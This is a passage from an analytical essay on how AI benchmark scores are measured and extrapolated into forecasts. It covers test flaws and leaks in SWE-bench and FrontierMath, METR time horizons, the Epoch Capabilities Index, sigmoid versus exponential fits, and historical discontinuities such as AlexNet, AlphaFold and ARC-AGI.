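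The other fault was in the tests. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that weren't in the description. One set of tests, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

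These percentages apply only to the problems that were hard for o3, not to the whole set. They amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If a model can pass those only by luck or inside knowledge, the highest score to expect from a capable, uncontaminated model is about 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. Someone extrapolating the series might have concluded that progress in AI coding was slowing, when models were approaching the highest score the tests allowed.

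Bad tests lower scores, while leaks raise them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning contained information from the project's later release notes, including the name of an option that the tests required but the description didn't. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month rise. This makes the last few points of the series nearly worthless as evidence, though it doesn't prove that leaks caused the rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

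OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken and a panel of engineers flagged 34.1%.

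If a third of the tasks are broken, only about 66% are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark. With the lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is still about 8%. Some of these passes probably came from tests so lax that they accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. The rise from 23.3% is far too large for passes on broken tasks to explain all of it, but a forecaster can't tell how much of the upper part reflects coding ability.

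### Who can see FrontierMath?

FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, so it avoids SWE-bench's main weakness. It has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of research-level problems, Tier 4. It is a held-out test for most companies, but OpenAI has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this at the time. By the time of GPT-5.4, Epoch AI counted 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, of which OpenAI had all the statements and 237 of the solutions. OpenAI also had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, and Epoch withheld the other 20. OpenAI agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally, according to a statement from Epoch in the online discussion *FrontierMath was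 funded by OpenAI*.

The withheld problems allow a check for misuse, because if OpenAI's models had benefited from its access, they should do better on the problems it can see. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 visible problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld ones (50%). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports this as no evidence of overfitting. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the withheld ones. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, but Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

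This is reassuring about large leaks, but less so about small ones. Each withheld Tier 4 problem is worth five points on its part of the test, and the two parts may not be equally hard. If the withheld problems are easier, the comparison could hide a modest benefit from access. The results of successive models aren't independent checks either, because the models tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, for instance, solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved between them. A stronger check would use other companies' models as a control. If Claude or Gemini also did better on the withheld part by a similar margin, the gap would reflect a difference in difficulty, and OpenAI's access would have had no visible effect.

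### From 5% to 97.6% on a changing test

Keeping FrontierMath secret didn't ensure that its answers were correct. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, it removed seven of the 50 problems and corrected 12.

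Secrecy may even have prolonged the errors, because outsiders couldn't check the problems. But SWE-bench Verified was public and its flawed tests also lasted about a year and a half, so publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee a sound answer key.

The table gives the main data points in the Tier 4 series. The launch figure comes from a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and the 48% figure comes from a secondary source, AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*. The two June 2026 scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

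| System | Tier 4 score | Version | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Old | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Old | Epoch's usual software |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Old | Three of 48 problems marked wrong after connection errors |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Old | Epoch staff ran it by hand on the ChatGPT website |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Old | – |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | Old | A system that coordinates AI agents |
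| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | Corrected | Epoch's standard software, maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected | Epoch's standard software, maximum effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected | – |

People who quote this series often reduce it to 5%, 48% and 97.6%. A system built around models scored the 48%, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on its own, and a single model scored the 97.6% on a different set of problems. The test conditions had also changed before the correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch let models use ten times as much text per problem, because they kept running out, and then reran only a selection of recent models. In January 2026 it repaired two faulty Tier 4 problems and raised several scores.

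Nineteen of the original 50 Tier 4 problems needed correcting or removing. If no system could get credit for any of those, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%, and a score of 48% meant solving about 77% of the sound problems. Some of the errors were probably less damaging than that, so the comparable figure is between 48% and 77%. By this rough calculation, the jump to 97.6%, which looks like the steepest part of the curve, was between about 20 and 50 points.

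The errors may also have led people to underestimate what models could solve. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than 100 runs by different models and counted a problem as solved if any run had solved it. The total seemed likely to level off below 70%. Some of the remaining problems were surely too hard for the models of the day, but if none of the 42% that turned out to contain errors could be marked right, the errors alone would have limited the total to about 58%.

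The scores on the corrected version can at least be compared with each other. Two of its 43 Tier 4 problems are public and don't count, which leaves 41. Fable 5's 88% corresponds to 36 of these and Astra's 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, corresponds to 40, so the record rose by four problems between June and September. 量子位 reports that Astra then solved the one problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrected series lasted about three months, too short to fit a trend to.

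### Joining old scores to new ones

When a test changes, a forecaster can still use the old scores if enough systems have taken both versions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, argues that forecasters should estimate the relation between two versions before they combine them. In its simplest form the relation is

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

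where g is the scale on which one compares the scores, such as a logarithm. If β is 1, the new version only moves every score up or down by a fixed amount, and the old rate of progress carries over. Otherwise the revision has changed the apparent rate as well. The ImageNet line has this form, with a β of 1.11.

Costa applied the method to data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For seven systems measured on both the old and new versions of METR's task set, he found a β of about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale. A doubling of task length on the old version therefore corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so joining the two series would have made progress appear to speed up at the join. With only seven systems, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change in the rate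 would take roughly 23 to 31 systems. Recht and colleagues had more than 60 for ImageNet, which gave them a narrower interval of 1.07 to 1.19.

Test makers rarely rerun that many old models, and the chance is temporary because companies withdraw old models from service. These reruns deserve more attention because, in the cases with usable numbers, faults that secrecy can't fix distorted the leading scores more than leaks did. Leaked arithmetic problems barely affected the best models on GSM1k, while slightly harder photographs lowered the best ImageNet models' scores by more than ten points. Errors affected 42% of the problems in a test that was mostly secret. SWE-bench Verified could be an exception, but nobody has measured how much its leaks raised scores.

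## How is a series of scores turned into a forecast?

Even when all the scores in a series are comparable, a forecaster has to make several choices to get a predicted date from them. The arithmetic is simple, but each choice can move that date by months or years.

### From two scores to a date

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% a year ago and is 40% now. The forecaster first needs a metric, here the share of questions that a system gets right. The choice of metric can change the forecast. When AlQuraishi redrew his protein graph with a stricter measure, a solution looked further off.

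The forecaster then keeps only the record scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as a record if no earlier system scored higher. Without this rule, the trend would include the small, cheap models that companies release alongside their best ones. The rule leaves few data points, and it favours lucky results, just as picking the best of many submissions does.

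The next step is to choose a curve. In the example, a straight line adds 20 points every year. The usual alternative is a straight line in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. The odds, p/(1−p), are the number of right answers for each wrong one. They rose from 1/4 to 2/3 in the example, so the log-odds line multiplies them by 8/3 every year.

| | Straight line | Log-odds line | Log-odds line, ceiling of 84% |
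|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 more year | 60% | 64% | 61% |
| After 2 more years | 80% | 83% | 74% |
| After 3 more years | 100% | 93% | 80% |
| Reaches 95% after | 2.75 years | 3.4 years | Never |

The first two curves reach 95% about eight months apart. The straight line also passes 100% soon afterwards, while the log-odds line flattens as it approaches 100%. The last column is for a test on which faulty questions limit the score to 84%, roughly as in SWE-bench Verified, so it replaces the odds with p/(0.84−p). Its forecast for the first year is only three points below the ordinary log-odds forecast, so a forecaster who didn't know about the faulty questions would get little warning from the scores.

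The forecaster fits a curve by minimising its distance from the known scores, usually measured as the sum of squared errors. With two scores, all three curves pass through both points exactly, so the fit can't help to choose between them. With more scores, the forecaster must decide whether to measure the errors in percentage points or in log-odds, and this choice can change which curve fits best.

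After extending the curve, the forecaster should state the forecast's margin of error. If the test has 100 questions, chance alone gives the first score a standard error of 4 points and the second about 5. The straight-line forecast for three years ahead equals four times the second score minus three times the first, so if the two errors are independent, its standard error is about 23 points. This figure covers only luck on the questions, not the possibility that the curve is wrong. A forecaster can get a rough idea of that second error from a backtest, which involves hiding the later scores, fitting the curve to the earlier ones and seeing how far off its predictions are.

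### Going through an intermediate rating

Forecasters often have scores from only a few systems on the benchmark they care about. Pimpale and colleagues deal with this in two steps, the first of which is to forecast a measure with a longer record. They use Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings work as they do in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

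Elo = a × release date + b

benchmark score = σ(c × Elo + d)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns log-odds back into a fraction. The second equation is therefore the log-odds line from the example, with Elo in place of time. The team fits the first equation only to models that set a record, because it describes how the frontier moves. The team fits the second to all its models, because weaker ones also provide evidence of how Elo relates to benchmark score.

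They backtested this method and five others on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Predicting record scores directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using Elo as an intermediate step reduced this to 9.5, and using a summary of each model's scores across benchmarks reduced it to 8.2. They chose Elo anyway, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating. But when they predicted from training compute instead of release date, adding the Elo step raised the error from 11.9 to 19.7 points.

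The differences between methods are weak evidence of which forecasts better, because each test period contained few record models and some periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of how the method performs over longer periods. Their main forecasts, published in early 2025, were for January 2026.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are 54% with a simple harness (the software around a model during a test) and 87% with the best harnesses available. They differ so much because the harness strongly affects the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. The higher forecast also exceeds the benchmark's effective limit of about 84% because it assumes a ceiling of 100%.

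Their intervals are wide and lopsided. They expected the best harnesses to score 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. To get these intervals, the team randomly resampled its data 10,000 times and refitted the curves each time. The intervals are lopsided because a shallow slope delays the date by many years, while a steep one can bring it forward by only a year or so.

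### Measuring tasks in human time

A forecast in percentages stops being useful near 100%. METR's time horizon has no such limit, because it measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)* introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR starts by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. It then has each model attempt every task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

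P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, which a model usually finishes several times faster than a person. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier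 AI Models*.

About 85% of the tasks are private, so most of the suite is a held-out test. To guard against its own tuning, METR chooses the harness on a small set of development tasks and then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. For open models, METR looks for a hosting company that can run the private tasks without keeping the data.

METR fits a straight trend line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and the slope gives a doubling time. Two models are enough to illustrate the calculation. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released about 273 days later in November 2025, at 320 minutes.

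320 / 60 = 5.33, and log₂ 5.33 = 2.42 doublings

273 days / 2.42 = 113 days per doubling

METR's own fits use more models, and their results depend heavily on the starting date. The doubling time was about 197 days over the full series from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A 40-hour working week is 2.9 doublings above 320 minutes, so the horizon would reach it in August 2026 at the fastest of these rates, October 2026 at 113 days per doubling and June 2027 at the slowest. A forecaster couldn't check any of these dates on the current suite, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

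The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At 113 days per doubling, starting from the top of that range would make the forecast date about four months earlier, and starting from the bottom would make it about three months later.

METR later found a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR (2026) explained in March that fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on early models. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time in the two-model calculation would rise from 113 to 130 days.

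The choice of tasks can matter more than the correction did. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of its main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

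### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Another way to keep a trend going after a test saturates is to connect it to harder tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 38 benchmarks and 179 models. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. It assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

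score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly a benchmark saturates. A model one unit of capability above the difficulty scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 98% on one with a slope of 4. Epoch AI compares the method to chess websites, where both players and puzzles have ratings, so a player's results on puzzles of known difficulty show how strong the player is.

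A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If one model has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another has scores on the same medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the easy and hard ones. The team had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. It left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

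The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores about 150.

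The fit doesn't use the models' release dates. The team then plotted the record models' capabilities against release date and found that they rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three years at that rate adds 1.65 units, about three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The team projected a capability of around 4.4 for October 2028. Adding 1.65 to GPT-5's score gives 4.3, and the ends of the interval give 4.0 and 4.7. These figures assume that the trend continues, and the team notes that a slowdown in computing growth or the use of AI in AI research could change it.

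A capability of 4.4 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues also translated the scale into time horizons. They fitted this formula to models with known values of both:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. The team forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But the formula gives about 115,000 minutes for a capability of 4.4, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks around the clock, and neither matches the 17-week figure. A difference of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by about 45%, so rounding could explain some of the mismatch. A horizon measured in weeks is also far beyond the few hours that the data covered.

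The common scale is also less reliable at its upper end. Few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so there is little data on where the curves for those benchmarks turn upwards. Ho and colleagues think the program probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If so, a forecaster who used those estimates to predict when models would reach 50% would get dates that were too late.

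### Would a levelling-off curve fit as well?

METR's exponential trend has no ceiling, but most kinds of growth eventually slow. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

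That comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues judged both curves by their errors in minutes. They fitted the sigmoid to keep those errors small, whereas METR's line keeps errors small on a logarithmic scale. When errors are squared, missing a three-hour horizon by 20 minutes counts 100 times as much as missing a two-minute horizon by 2 minutes, even though the second error is a factor of two. The long horizons of 2025 therefore dominate the result. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on the data they had fitted. They present the sigmoid as an alternative to continued exponential growth and consider both plausible.

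Later measurements soon exceeded the simple sigmoid's ceiling, which is twice the curve's height at its steepest point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for a model from April 2025 and 109 for one from July, so the curve should level off at roughly 200 minutes. METR measured Opus 4.5, which came out later in the same month as the last model in the fit, at 289 minutes on the same version of the suite. The interval around that estimate, 110 to 1,268 minutes, was too wide for this result alone to rule out the sigmoid, but by May 2026 METR's measurements had reached the 16-hour limit of its suite.

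Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. One can keep rising while the other levels off, so the product can look exponential for years. The fitted curves are steepest in November 2024 for basic models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless a further breakthrough adds another sigmoid.

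On this view, extending METR's line assumes that new sources of improvement will keep arriving in time to replace the old ones. This has happened repeatedly in AI, but it isn't guaranteed. Scores can stay flat until the next source arrives, as CASP's did in the decade before 2012.

METR replies that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and that a sigmoid fitted only to its early part can give very different ceilings after small changes in the data. The mathematics supports the second point. At 10% of its ceiling, a sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential it started from, and at half its ceiling it is 50% below. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was more than twice the central estimate. A measurement of one model with that much uncertainty could hardly reveal a slowdown before the halfway point, though a run of models would reveal it sooner. This also weakens METR's first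 point, because growth well below a ceiling would show no visible slowing either.

### Capability has no natural unit

Any claim about the speed of progress assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of improvement, which nobody has shown for AI capability. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were 60, 214 and 320 minutes. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was larger in minutes than all the progress up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was only about 0.6 doublings, compared with about four from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

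The time people need for a task may grow much faster than its difficulty, although time seems an intuitive unit. A programmer might fix a spelling mistake in one minute and need a month to track down a rare fault in an operating system. The second task takes about 10,000 times as long, but few people would say it requires 10,000 times the ability. If each small increase in difficulty multiplies the time people need, steady progress in ability will look exponential when measured in minutes of human time.

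The ECI has a similar problem. Its formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, because both are one step in log-odds. Another S-shaped formula might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If test makers add mostly mathematics and coding tests just as companies start training models for those subjects, the index can rise faster without a matching gain in other abilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also find real differences between models that can't be captured in one number, since Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on a test that involves images.

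This objection is strong against claims that AI is "accelerating" or has become "twice as capable", but weaker against forecasts of when AI will reach a particular score. Such a forecast needs a scale on which past progress was regular, but the steps on that scale don't have to represent equal amounts of ability. Plotting the same curve in minutes or in doublings doesn't change the date on which it passes 40 hours. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, each yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so a straight line on their scale and an exponential in METR's minutes can describe the same trend. One graph seems to show steady progress and the other an explosion mostly because they use different units.

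A forecaster still has to assume that the regularity will last. The regularity could come partly from how people built the scale, especially if the makers of an index keep adding new tests.

### A thin record from few sources

A smooth trend is less convincing if most of its points come from one group's measurements. In Costa's record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026, METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Although the results came from 16 sources, they were as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had contributed equally. Any bias in METR's tasks or methods would affect all 52 of its results, and collecting more results from METR wouldn't average it out.

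The record also makes it hard to explain the trend, because only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing used in training. Closed models often lack the estimate because their developers don't publish the necessary details, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a time horizon. A forecaster predicting time horizons from training computing would have to fit a curve to those seven systems.

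Costa says this doesn't make forecasting impossible. He selected the systems himself and built the record partly around METR's measurements, so the 73% applies to his collection, not the whole field. The shortage of computing estimates also matters less to anyone who forecasts from release dates. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates for their final forecasts partly for this reason.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other groups' benchmarks, including tests of self-driving and computer use. METR reports similar exponential trends with different absolute horizons. This makes it less likely that the growth is specific to one set of software tasks, but the data for many of these benchmarks were weaker, and METR again did the analysis. The agreement between time horizons and the scale of Ho and colleagues is more independent evidence,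 since that scale draws on dozens of benchmarks. It isn't fully independent, because test makers and companies have concentrated on many of the same skills.

A longer record of forecasts with known outcomes would provide a better check than another fitted curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, concludes that the field has too few such forecasts to calibrate its methods and too little independent testing of its influential forecasting models. It recommends that organisations with no stake in the result compare those models' predictions with what happens.

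## How often does a single method break a trend?

Every forecasting method in the previous section extends a curve, so each fails if someone invents a technique that produces a jump well beyond the trend. The best-informed forecast in protein structure prediction failed this way when AlphaFold 2 appeared. To allow for such jumps, a forecaster needs to know roughly how common they are, which requires a measure that works on very different kinds of record.

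### Measuring a jump in years

The most systematic count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last revised substantially in 2020. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived:

discontinuity = (new record − old record) / past rate per year − years since the old record

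In the group's example, the record is 600 units, set five years ago, and progress has been two units a year. A new invention then reaches 800 units. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention came 95 years early.

Measuring an improvement in years of progress at the past rate lets us compare bridges with computer programs. But the result depends heavily on that rate, which the researcher has to choose by deciding whether earlier growth was linear or exponential and whether it had recently changed pace. If the past rate was close to zero, almost any improvement will look like centuries of progress.

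AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more. It also calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it. This judgement is subjective, but it helps to exclude apparent jumps caused only by sparse or noisy earlier data.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 technological trends, although its closing summary counts 38. Ten events caused large, robust jumps. They include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Five more events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were so unclear that Grace didn't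 find these cases remarkable.

About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. These jumps occurred an average of 0.001 times per year per trend and made up 1.4% of new data points. The yearly figure includes long stretches of history with hardly any data, so the figure per data point is probably more useful for a benchmark.

Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary trend. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and describes its result as a "loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar trends. It may also have missed some jumps because it studied only part of the history of some trends, but the search for dramatic cases seems to be the bigger bias.

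The size of a jump can depend on a small detail of the metric, such as message length. The 1858 telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in the time needed to send 140 characters across the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

The choice of curve can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern*, an 1850s steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the British warships Grace used as a comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which rises ever faster towards a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

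The two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program and image recognition, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. The chess rating rose so smoothly that Grace singles out a point in 2008 for being four years ahead of the trend.

### AlexNet fell short, but so would a perfect system

The ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, began in 2010. In its first two years, every entry got at least a quarter of the photographs wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that scans an image with layers of small learned filters, got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on how one expresses the error rate.

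Readers can reproduce this result from the winning error rates, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) lists as 28.2% for 2010 and 25.8% for 2011.

| Scale | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of error | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
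| 1 / error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts finds the lower two scales more plausible than the raw error rate, because reducing errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing them from 2% to 1%. But there were only two earlier competitions, too few to check which scale gives a straight line. The past rate of progress also comes from a single difference of 2.4 points. If the 2011 winner had got 27% wrong instead of 25.8%, the top row would put AlexNet almost eight years early.

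The ten-year threshold is a poor fit for a benchmark like this one. A system that made no errors in 2012 would have gained 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress in one year. That is 9.75 years more than expected, just short of a ten-year jump on the raw error rate. On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet would have needed an error rate below 10%. Scores that have a maximum and are already rising fast leave little room for a jump that AI Impacts would count, so the lack of such jumps on AI benchmarks is weak evidence that progress is smooth. Many benchmarks saturate within a few years, and on those a two-year jump is enough to ruin a forecast.

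### How far ahead was AlphaFold?

AlQuraishi estimates that the first AlphaFold's gain over the previous CASP round was 1.8 times the recent average gain per round. Rounds are two years apart, so AlphaFold made about 3.6 years of progress in two years, which put it 1.6 years ahead of the trend. It was on schedule if the baseline is the 2016 gain alone, but it could have been a century early if the baseline is the decade before 2012, when yearly progress was close to zero.

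AlphaFold 2's score for the overall fold came about two years ahead of trend. The best scores on the hardest proteins rose from a little over 60 to about 85 in two years. On AlQuraishi's trend line, which rose by about six points a year, that gain of roughly 25 points would have taken about four years. Even a perfect score of 100 would have been only four or five years ahead of this line, so the ceiling limits how large a lead the measure can show here too.

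The jump was much larger for fine detail. If AlQuraishi remembers his earlier expectations correctly, AlphaFold 2 was most of a decade early. Both estimates describe the same predictions in the same contest. They differ because one is based on when methods were expected to get the fold right, and the other on when they were expected to get the details right.

### Sudden gains on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI has produced some of the steepest recent gains on tasks that are at least partly hidden. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of the first edition. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. Language models had previously taken four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

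At that earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, the rise from 5% to 75.7% equals more than 50 years of progress. But GPT-4o didn't hold the record. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, programs built specially for the puzzles had raised the best score on the private tasks from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. At that rate of 22.5 points a year, o3's lower score of 75.7% was about 11 months ahead of them. This comparison is rough, because it mixes two hidden sets and those programs ran on far smaller budgets. The 50-year figure describes the break in the progress of general-purpose language models, while the 11-month figure describes how far o3 moved beyond the best earlier result by any method.

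One method, training for long reasoning, accounts for much of the gain. OpenAI had introduced it with o1-preview, which scored 18% three months before o3. Extra computing added another 12 points, and OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so practice on the format may have contributed. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 53% at its medium setting. Other companies have since passed the original result. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task.

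ARC Prize published the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and the released version of o3 scored about 3% on it. The best entry in that year's contest reached 24% on the private tasks, and by 2026 the search-based solver from the first section had scored 72.9% on hidden tasks. This rise is hard to credit to a single method. *ARC Prize 2025* emphasises refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly proposes, checks and revises a solution, but several groups built these loops on top of language models that were also improving.

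ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. ARC Prize then reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

The first of these rises has no earlier rate to compare it with. For Astra's score, a forecaster could use the rate from March to July, though it comes from only two points. The table shows the result on the raw scale and in log-odds, which the previous section used for scores with a ceiling.

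| Astra's score | Against a straight line | Against a log-odds line |
|---|---|---|
| 62.7% (Standard harness) | About 3 months early | On schedule |
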